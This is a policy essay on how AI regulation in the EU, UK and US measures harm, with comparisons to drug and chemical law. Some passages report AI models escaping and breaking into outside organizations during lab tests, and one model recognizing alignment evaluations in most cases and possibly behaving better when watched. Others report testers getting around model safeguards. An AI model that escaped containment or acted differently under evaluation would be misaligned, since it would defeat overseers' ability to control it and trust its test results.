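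The FRONTIER Act shows how hard capture is to prevent. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed assessor, so an assessor that gave bad marks might lose its client. To counter this, the bill would require assessors to show that they are independent of the industry, and government auditors would report on that independence every year. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to be careful.

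Capture can affect measurement too. A company that helps choose the tests can favor those its products pass. Outsiders can detect this more easily than a bad rule, as long as they can see the data and run their own tests. Forgoing public measurement wouldn't prevent the problem. Whittlestone and Clark expect companies to fund measurement that suits their commercial interests if governments don't act.

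Another objection is that a central body could make early mistakes hard to correct. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, and the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. States couldn't fill the gap by requiring their own safety disclosures or audits, because the preemption clause applies to developers of AI models of any size, so Congress would have to amend the law.

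Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation, expansion in stages and expiry dates to keep institutions flexible. These work for rules, but an expiry date doesn't suit a long-running record. A record's definitions can also become outdated, and changing them can make harm appear to rise or fall. The usual remedy is to collect data under both the old and new definitions for a year or so, which shows how much of the change is due to the new wording. An office that keeps the original reports can also recount them under the new definition.

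Central measurement is more vulnerable to a single political decision. Hadfield mentions a US executive order that placed requirements on some AI developers. A later administration rescinded it. An office could disappear just as quickly if a cabinet secretary can dismiss its head and Congress sets its budget each year.

Suppose a national office has a 5% chance of closing in any year, while three separate state offices each have a 10% chance (invented figures). After ten years, the national office has about a 60% chance of still being open. There is a 72% chance that at least one state office is still open, but only a 4% chance that all three are. On these figures, separate offices are more likely to preserve some record, but less likely than a national office to preserve one that covers the whole country. The calculation assumes that the state offices close independently of one another,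 but a court might strike down all three laws at once.

Keeping copies elsewhere would protect data already collected at little cost. Trahan's office similarly argued that letting state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the June draft would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But attorneys general are prosecutors and may have no staff who can turn reports into statistics. Universities or state health agencies could do that better, if the law let them hold the data.

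Companies fear that officials will leak trade secrets, and outsiders fear that officials will keep evidence of danger from the public. Hadfield compares the registry to a tax office, which sees commercial details without publishing them. The FRONTIER Act is more open, since developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment and explain what they had removed. Officials could review redactions that seemed too broad. But the bill exempts officials' copies from freedom of information requests, so a researcher who distrusted a redaction couldn't get the original that way.

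Users have a stronger privacy claim than companies do. A government office that held people's conversations with chatbots would have records of their illnesses, affairs and political opinions, which a later government could misuse. Whittlestone and Clark's plan avoids this by giving officials only the access an ordinary customer has, but that access is too limited to measure rates of harm. As a compromise, independent reviewers could grade a random sample of conversations on the company's premises and send the government only the totals. The law could also forbid officials to use the data against individuals, as US law already does with census answers. These limits are easier to impose on an office that only measures than on one that also investigates offenses.

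The objection most relevant to measurement is that officials may neglect what they can't count. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation works best on problems people can quantify and struggles with other harms. An office could easily count crisis referrals but would find it much harder to count teenagers who gradually stop confiding in their friends, or job applicants who feel that nobody considered them as people. If legislators acted only on the official figures, better measurement could make policy worse for those groups.

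Kaminski also warned that risk regulation can disguise policy choices as technical ones. The FRONTIER Act would do this by defining risk mitigation as acceptable when it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have private assessors judge whether developers have met that standard. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, but how many cured diseases would justify that chance is a moral and political question that more data would not answer.

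Giving measurement and rulemaking to different bodies would keep the office that estimates a risk from also deciding whether the public should bear it. The choice of what to count would still be partly political, so legislators should make it openly and revisit it. The measurement office could also interview people who say AI has harmed them and publish, alongside its figures, a list of the harms it doesn't count.

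## What central AI bodies in the EU, UK and US measure now

The critics' fifth premise is that a coordinated institution would fill the evidence gap at acceptable cost. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States already have central bodies that study AI, though none works quite as the critics propose. Each could measure what models can do, how people use AI, what harm occurs, and what a rule changes. So far they know a good deal about the first and much less about the rest:

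| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Developers test their own models and answer to the AI Office | The AI Security Institute tests models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models |
| How people use AI | Business surveys | Business surveys and a survey on emotional support | Business surveys |
| What harm occurs | Incident reports on the most capable models, none yet on high-risk systems | No general duty to report | No general national duty to report |
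| What a rule changes | Full review due in 2029 | Evaluation plan promised in 2024 | No body has this task |

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more uses of AI than any American state law. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for sensitive uses such as hiring, schooling and policing, or are built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act provides for three sources of data on these systems.

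The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) requires a company to register a system for a sensitive use in a public database before putting it on the market. Systems that run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A company must also register a system that it has concluded qualifies for an exception and isn't high-risk. This partly solves the problem that Cornell's students had in New York, where they couldn't tell what an employer's silence meant, because a European maker of hiring software has to disclose that it is relying on the exception.

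However, the database will be less informative than the EU first planned. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Among other changes, it removed the requirement that companies claiming the exception enter a short summary of their reasons and a list of the countries where they sell the system. Outsiders will see which exception a company claims but not why it thinks the exception applies.

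Most entries in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. But each product gets one entry, whether it ranks 500 job applicants a year or five million, so the database can't provide the number of people affected, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

Another source is post-market monitoring, in which a company keeps collecting data on how its system performs after release. The Commission was going to write a binding template for companies' monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The stated reason is to let companies tailor monitoring to their own organizations. This may well make monitoring cheaper, but two makers of hiring software could then define an error differently, and an official who asked both for their figures would have the same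 trouble as the reviewers of Alberta's pipelines.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but only those involving high-risk systems. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies normally have 15 days to report, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Reports go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, which notifies the Commission, so the EU would have a central record. Companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list as a category, so a death like those that led to California's chatbot law might not be reportable under this rule.

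### What the Omnibus postponed

The core high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

It left the articles on registration and incident reporting in place. Henning (2026) pointed out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies might still have to register by August 2, 2026, although the Commission didn't expect to have a database until the second half of 2027. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so a company can argue that it has nothing to register or report yet.

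| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Database of high-risk systems | Duty not formally postponed, but no database until the second half of 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | Articles not formally postponed, but little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
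| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | In force since December 2, 2026 |

The delay was mainly because companies didn't have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development. Several countries were also late setting up their national authorities.

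Some of this is a cost of breadth. New York City could define one statistic for one kind of software and start enforcing its law within two years of passing it. The EU needs workable standards for risk management, data quality and accuracy that suit exam software as well as medical devices. (New York's statistic turned out to be not very informative, so speed has its own costs.)

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time without fixing this. Other critics worry about what companies will do with that time. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press (*EU's AI Act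 Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems before the rules start.

Researchers could compare new systems with the old ones that the exemption leaves outside the rules, but if Lagodinsky is right, the comparison would be badly misleading. As an invented example, suppose companies plan to release 1,000 hiring tools around the starting date. Half come from careful companies, and 5% of those have serious faults. The other half come from careless companies, and 15% of those do. The careless companies rush to release three quarters of their tools before the starting date, while the careful ones release only a quarter of theirs by then. Serious faults would then affect 12.5% of the early tools and 7.5% of the later ones. The rules would appear to have cut the rate of serious faults by 40%, even though no company had changed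 its tools.

The monitoring and reporting duties don't cover exempt systems either, so the EU will have records on the new systems but very little on the old ones. Researchers may therefore be unable to compare the two.

The Omnibus says that late standards and late national authorities made the Act's burden on companies "heavier than expected", and that consultations revealed the need for changes. This was reasonable evidence about costs, but nobody could offer comparable evidence about the benefits of the high-risk rules because the rules hadn't started. Companies start preparing for a law before it protects anyone, so its costs usually appear before its benefits, and legislators who revise it early will tend to hear more about the costs.

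The Omnibus made the Act less uniform in two places. It moved most AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law, calling this a "sectoral approach", and it added the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The recital justifying the ban refers to a "proliferation" of such tools but gives no count of tools or victims. In adding the ban, EU legislators dealt with a vivid new harm much as American states do, with a specific rule. The ban is easy to defend morally, but it took effect across the EU on one day, and the Omnibus doesn't require anyone to count the images before and after.

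The Commission must publish a full evaluation of the Act by August 2, 2029. The Omnibus delayed the rules on sensitive uses and regulated products but not this deadline, so the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the former and 12 months with the latter, instead of three years and two years. Under the Act, the Commission's reviews should look closely at national authorities' resources, the penalties they impose, the standards adopted and the number of companies entering the market. These mostly describe what regulators and companies do. The Commission may also study whether fewer people suffer harm, but the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to collect the data it would need.

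### The first months of enforcement on general-purpose models

The rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, already apply. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

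The public sees little of this apart from the training summaries, but the AI Office has probably learned more about the summer's escapes than California has. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. California didn't treat the attack on Hugging Face as reportable, but Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act.

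In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the Act's limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

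*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to study the company's response, so the Commission is asking for information that voluntary disclosure left out. This is the best evidence so far that a central body with legal powers can fill gaps that companies leave.

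This evidence is still modest. The Commission had to ask how many incidents there were, so it evidently didn't have a complete count from routine reports. The reported questions don't cover how many tests the companies ran, so the Commission still couldn't calculate the rate of incidents per test. It also relies on the companies' own accounts for the facts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results.

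The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6. Formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

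The Omnibus gave the AI Office another power that could matter more for measurement. The office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which seems to include the leading chatbots. It can order the company to keep data it would otherwise delete, which could preserve chatbot conversations from before a rule began. However, the office can use this power, and the data it collects, only to check compliance with the Act. It would also need strict privacy limits before keeping millions of people's conversations.

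In November the AI Office presented its advisory bodies with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. If the Office published a version regularly, using the same definitions each time, it would begin to build the common record that the EU lacks.

### What the UK promised and what it built

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, rather than creating a central rulebook. These regulators would apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness. A central function within government would monitor risks across the economy and evaluate how well the arrangement worked.

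In principle, this is close to what many critics of piecemeal lawmaking want, since it combines specialized rules with shared measurement. However, in a response quoted in Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024), the Royal Statistical Society wrote that dividing responsibility among existing regulators "does not meet the scale of the challenge" and called for central leadership.

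In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it had recruited a team to monitor risks, whose work would include evaluating how effective government and regulators' actions were. It planned an economy-wide register of AI risks to serve as a "single source of truth". It also promised a monitoring and evaluation plan and said it would consult that spring on the metrics and data sources.

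The UK government asked 13 regulators and a product safety office to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April 2024, including an analysis of the risks in their sectors. But it let each one decide the "form and substance" of its update, so nobody could add the results together. Regulators shared £10 million to build their skills, or about £700,000 each if all 14 had received equal amounts. They had no statutory duty to apply the government's AI principles or to send it comparable data.

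The UK government then changed at the July 2024 general election. No evaluation of the approach appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether the UK's principles have changed what regulators or companies do. The plan depended on ministers' intentions, so a new government could easily drop it.

The UK has done much better at measuring models. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how easily users can defeat their safeguards, and whether the models evade control. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute says it found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But experts needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

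This measurement of companies' behavior is useful and shows a large improvement. It does not show the effect of regulation, because the UK had no binding rule on such safeguards and the institute had no group of developers under a rule to compare with others. Competition, public pressure or voluntary commitments could each explain the change.

The institute has also surveyed 2,028 people in the UK about one kind of AI use. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. If the survey is representative, about two million adults are daily users. American legislators lacked this kind of denominator when they wrote their companion chatbot laws. Nobody could calculate a rate of harm until the institute repeated the survey regularly and someone counted harms among the same people.

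Even the capability tests may be getting harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models may behave better in such cases than in ordinary use, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same problem.

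In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill, with an independent regulator to enforce transparency and compliance, according to TechRadar's opinion piece *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. More than 70 members of both houses have separately backed calls for regulation. A regulator with statutory powers could demand the data that the 2023 plan never secured. Parliament would still have to tell it to evaluate the rules as well as enforce them, since New York City's experience suggests that an enforcement agency won't necessarily evaluate rules unless told to.

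### What the US tests and counts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that the House draft would have expanded, also mainly measures what models can do. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and focuses particularly on security risks and foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

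A business choosing a model could use that result immediately, but a legislator would need to know more, such as how many people make such requests and whether the answers help them do harm. The center reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a hobbyist may download ten and run none.

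The best official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys businesses. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the share at 20% for 2025. The US and EU figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different years and Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

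The share of businesses that use AI can also be far from the share of people it affects. A town might have nine shops with five workers each and a hospital with 955. If only the hospital uses AI, 10% of the town's employers use it, but more than 95% of its workers have an employer that does. The 10% figure would be the same whether the hospital used AI to write newsletters or to decide which patients to treat first.

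These surveys help track how fast AI spreads. To estimate the effects of a hiring law, though, researchers would need to know how many applicants an AI tool screened in each state, how many it rejected, and whether human recruiters would have treated those applicants differently. For a chatbot law, they would need to know how many conversations involved minors and how those minors fared afterward. Neither the three central bodies nor the statistical offices publish these figures.

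### Which gaps are failures

Most of the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so it is too early to judge them. As with Colorado's original act, the lack of evidence so far doesn't prove that broad laws produce none. It is still fair to criticize choices that will limit the evidence collected once the rules apply, such as the optional monitoring template, the deleted explanations and the exemption for older systems.

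The rules on general-purpose models have been enforceable for only four months. They allow the Commission to ask questions that American states can't or don't ask, but it is unknown whether the answers lead to safer models.

The UK government has less of an excuse for its missing results, because it announced a central evaluation function in 2023 and described the plan for it in 2024, and a first set of metrics should not take nearly three years. It failed to carry out the plan, so we don't know whether the plan would have worked. The American center has no results because Congress and successive administrations decided not to give it the job of evaluating rules.

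Neither broad laws nor central bodies have yet produced an estimate of what an AI rule changed. Central bodies have produced good tests of models, because a small expert team can run them with little outside help. Measuring a rule's effects is harder because it requires data from companies, hospitals and schools that a testing institute has no power to collect.

The EU could still learn from its delays if some countries set up their enforcement authorities a year or more after others. Researchers could then compare employers or schools in the early countries with those in the late ones, much as they did with breach-notification laws. The comparison would work better for studying local users of AI than for studying a developer that sells one product across the continent. All the countries, including those without a working authority, would need to record the same outcomes from the start, and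 they have until December 2027 to agree on which ones to record.

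## Medicines and chemicals: who must supply the evidence

National agencies have long regulated medicines and industrial chemicals in the United States, but for decades they didn't get the evidence they needed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned far more about which medicines work after 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that their medicines worked. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to gather evidence about a chemical before it could order a company to test it, and it ordered very few tests.

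### Medicines before and after 1962

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze, and the product killed more than 100 people. The FDA could act against it only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied it contained alcohol, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history from the agency.

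Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could start selling if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180. The act didn't require proof that a drug worked, and the evidence companies offered was often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company would give samples to a local doctor, who might write back that eight patients had taken the drug and "all got along fine".

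In 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide, a popular sedative, to severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the company's evidence was weak, but the company had already given samples to American doctors. The scandal led Congress to pass a stalled drug bill, the 1962 amendments, almost unanimously. Although the scandal was about safety, the bill's main change concerned effectiveness, a problem that Senate hearings had been documenting for years.

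The amendments required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a new drug works. They also ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

Congress applied the new standard to old drugs too. About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety between 1938 and 1962 were still on sale, and the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence that they worked. Thirty panels of six experts examined some 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After further analysis and some new trials, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved in those years were ineffective. (Some of these may have worked, since the FDA's test was whether anybody had good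 evidence that they did.)

The FDA had trouble removing these drugs from the market. Courts blocked its first attempts, and it faced a formal hearing on every drug. In 1970 it issued rules that required a company to offer well-controlled studies before it could get a hearing. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests and found that no company's data justified a hearing.

The FDA was as centralized in 1971 as in 1961, but the rules had changed on who had to produce the evidence and what happened to a product without it.

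Even so, the review is not finished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026, on tablets that combine two kinds of hormone, and a few open cases, including one on amphetamines. Drugs can stay on the market while their cases are open, so a company with weak evidence gains from every year of delay. But Congress did order a review of older drugs, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts most older high-risk systems until their makers significantly change them.

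### Whether the proof costs too much

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments did patients more harm than good. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, he weighed the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market against the loss of effective drugs that companies never introduced. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and an average of 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

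Many of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, as defenders of the law can argue, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. If a third of the 42 a year were ineffective, as in the FDA's review, the other 28 would have been worth having, which is still far more than 16.

The fall could also have had other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds. Economists later tried to separate the law's effect from these causes by comparing the American drug industry with the British one. The productivity of drug research fell in both countries but further in the United States, which suggests that the law caused only part of the decline.

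A better reply concerns what buyers can learn for themselves. Peltzman thought ineffective drugs cost consumers little, which is plausible if doctors and patients soon stop buying what doesn't help them. But often they can't tell. In the 1930s the FDA took the maker of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, to court. The maker produced letters from grateful customers, and the government matched them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. (The maker won, because the law at the time required proof of intent to defraud.)

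Two camps never settled whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily. An essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the dispute as having "no obvious way to decide who is right".

In 1992 Congress took another approach to the delay. Drug companies began paying fees that support the FDA's reviews, and the FDA committed to deadlines in return. A 1997 law set them at ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The FDA says the argument about delay faded after that. But the deadlines may have made reviews less careful. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter, Avorn and Zucker, who used approval times for all new molecular entities the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. If companies must supply evidence, the agency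 therefore also needs enough staff to review it.

### Britain's RECOVERY trial

Requiring sellers to prove their claims produces no evidence when no seller wants to make the claim. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that has been on sale for decades, so no company had much reason to pay for a large trial of it against covid-19. In early 2020 doctors disagreed about whether to treat the disease with steroids. Many guidelines advised against them, yet up to half of patients in some groups received them.

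The RECOVERY trial, which British public funders paid for, settled the question in about three months. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that doctors at 176 National Health Service organizations could enroll almost any patient hospitalized with covid-19. A website randomly assigned each patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several treatments. Staff then filled in a single follow-up form, and the researchers got other data, including deaths, from routine health records. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, which would be a serious weakness in a study of pain but matters much less when the outcome is death.

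RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients between March 19 and June 8, 2020. The dexamethasone comparison included 2,104 patients who were assigned the drug and 4,321 who were assigned usual care alone. These are the shares who died within 28 days:

| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
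| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug saved about one life for every eight patients on ventilators. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the death rate was higher with the drug. That difference could easily be due to chance, but doctors had no reason to give those patients the drug.

By chance, the patients on dexamethasone were 1.1 years older on average. The researchers adjusted for this, but they added the adjustment to their plan only after noticing the imbalance. Researchers can use such late changes to get a better result. But the unadjusted difference of 2.8 percentage points is still about 2.4 standard errors, so the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment.

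No doctor could have learned this from experience, because out of 40 typical patients, on average about nine would die if all of them took the drug and ten if none did.

Small trials would have done little better. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found a median target of 100 participants among the drug trials it assessed. A trial of 100 patients on ventilators, half of them on dexamethasone, would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting the benefit, even though these patients gained most. With a typical mix of hospital patients, the chance would have been about 6%. The 6,425 patients in RECOVERY's comparison could have filled 64 trials of this size, and most would have missed the benefit. Researchers could have pooled the results, but only if the trials had used similar doses and recorded the same outcomes.

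Much covid research did go that way. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, two FDA officials, reported on 2,895 trial arms worldwide (an arm is a group of patients who get the same treatment). Only about 5% of the arms, or about 145, were both randomized and large enough to be informative. Woodcock had given a similar figure, 6%, in 2020 in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*.

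The share of trials judged informative depends on the standard used and on whether researchers count trials or trial arms. PharmTech (2021) reported Woodcock's 5% as a share of more than 400 trials rather than of trial arms. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* used different criteria and still found only 29.9% of early trials on an American registry informative.

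The small trials also used up available patients. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022) reports that, according to participants in a workshop the FDA had requested, patient numbers and clinic capacity had often run low by the time larger, well-designed trials were starting.

This part of the record supports the critics of piecemeal lawmaking, since the problem was a lack of coordination. But a central program wasn't enough to fix it, since the United States also had one, ACTIV, under the National Institutes of Health. *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise* (Stern and Trusheim, 2024) compared ACTIV's trials of convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, with RECOVERY's. RECOVERY enrolled 5,795 patients in 232 days. ACTIV's three separate studies enrolled 1,163 in total, and the longest ran for 438 days.

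Stern and Trusheim point to the infrastructure each country already had. RECOVERY could find patients through the health service's electronic records, while each ACTIV site had to find its own. American AI regulators would face a similar problem if every chatbot company stored and graded its conversations differently.

### The chemicals law and its circle

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA authority over industrial chemicals. Having one national law and one agency is much of what critics of piecemeal AI laws want. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains why the EPA still struggled to get data. The law didn't require companies to supply data on toxicity and exposure. The EPA had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could demand data, and it often needed the missing data to show those risks.

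The EPA could also order tests without first showing that a chemical might be harmful, if companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment were exposed to it. But the agency had to establish that level of production and exposure, and then write a formal rule.

By 1990 the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and hadn't finished assessing those, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). By 2005 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. New chemicals weren't much better documented. GAO found in 2005 that companies had to test them before submitting them for review only if a specific rule required it. The EPA also asked companies to volunteer data on chemicals made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, but GAO reported that for more than 200 of these chemicals, the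 industry hadn't agreed to do so.

To illustrate this circle with invented figures, suppose 100 of 1,000 untested chemicals are dangerous. Existing studies raise concerns about 20 of the dangerous ones and, wrongly, about 18 of the safe ones. An agency that can order tests only where there is already evidence of risk will test those 38 and find 20 dangerous chemicals, while the other 80 stay on sale. The companies that have studied their products least are the least likely to receive a test order, which gives companies another reason not to document dangers.

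Requiring evidence of danger before ordering a test does save tests. In the example, the agency runs about two tests for each danger it finds, while testing all 1,000 chemicals would take ten. Some targeting makes sense when tests are expensive or kill many animals. But the agency could choose chemicals by how many people are exposed to them, which doesn't reward companies for knowing little.

Besides getting data, the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. According to GAO, by 2009 it had done so for five chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976. One was asbestos. The EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses of it, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the EPA hadn't supported it with "substantial evidence". Scientists already knew that asbestos causes lung cancer, but the court wanted more evidence on costs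 and alternatives, including proof that milder restrictions wouldn't be enough.

The 1962 drug amendments also use the phrase "substantial evidence", but they require a company to have that evidence before it can sell a drug. Under the chemicals law, the regulator needed it to stop a company from selling asbestos. The phrase does little to define how strong the proof must be in either law, but a gap in the evidence kept a drug off the market and allowed asbestos sales to continue.

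Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA can now order the tests it needs for a review without first finding a risk, and it must decide on each new chemical before a company can make it. It also no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

The new powers increased the EPA's workload. GAO had put the EPA's chemical reviews on its list of high-risk programs in 2009, and after the reform GAO still wrote that the EPA "needs to address capacity issues", as quoted by National Law Review. The FDA also had capacity problems before drug companies started paying for its reviewers.

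### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union took a different approach with REACH, a regulation on chemicals that came into force in 2007. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical a year must register it and submit a file on its properties and hazards. Larger volumes require more tests. In 2007, GAO compared REACH with the American law, including how many tests each might produce at different volumes.

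Under REACH, European officials don't have to suspect a chemical is harmful before they can get data on it. The law also applied to chemicals already on sale. Deadlines for these ran until 2018 and came earliest for the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances. As a result, Europe has files on more than 20,000 substances.

Many of these files are incomplete. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined files on chemicals in the highest volume band and reported in 2018 that about a third failed at least one of the requirements it checked. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the register, has asked for more information after most of its detailed checks. Its results probably overstate the problem, because it tends to pick files that already look deficient.

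Companies can legally avoid a test, for example by arguing that results for a similar chemical also apply to theirs. This argument is sometimes scientifically sound, but it can also be an excuse not to test. The European agency's first check is mostly whether the file is complete, not whether its arguments are sound. A company could therefore get its registration number, start selling, and face a proper check years later, if at all. The EU originally required the agency to check only 5% of files in each volume band and later raised this to 20%.

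Requiring companies to supply the evidence produced far more data than the American law did, but the quality of the data depended on how well they were checked. Even a faulty file is more useful to a regulator than no file, because the regulator can see what is missing and ask for it.

### What carries over to AI

AI laws can copy the rule that a product stays off the market until the company supplies the required evidence. New York City employers who post no audit of their hiring tools can keep using them at little risk. A legislature could instead let a company offer a companion chatbot to minors only after it has filed its number of users and the results of a standard set of test conversations. The legislature wouldn't have to ban the chatbot or first prove that it was dangerous. As the European files show, officials would need to check a random sample of the filings and be able to suspend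 a company whose figures were wrong.

Lawmakers must decide separately how much proof of safety to demand, and for AI the answer is disputed. The companion chatbot rule above would require data without setting any level of safety. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws also set standards that drugs had to meet, which added to the cost that Peltzman objected to.

AI is harder to test than a medicine because it changes so often. The dexamethasone in RECOVERY stayed the same throughout the trial, but a chatbot may change every week. If a company had to wait 60 days for approval of each version, its public version would be about eight versions behind. The delay would also hold up safety fixes, such as a better reply to a suicidal user. Companies could instead rerun the same tests automatically on each version and ask for permission only when the results get worse or the product gains a new function. The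 FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get some planned changes approved in advance.

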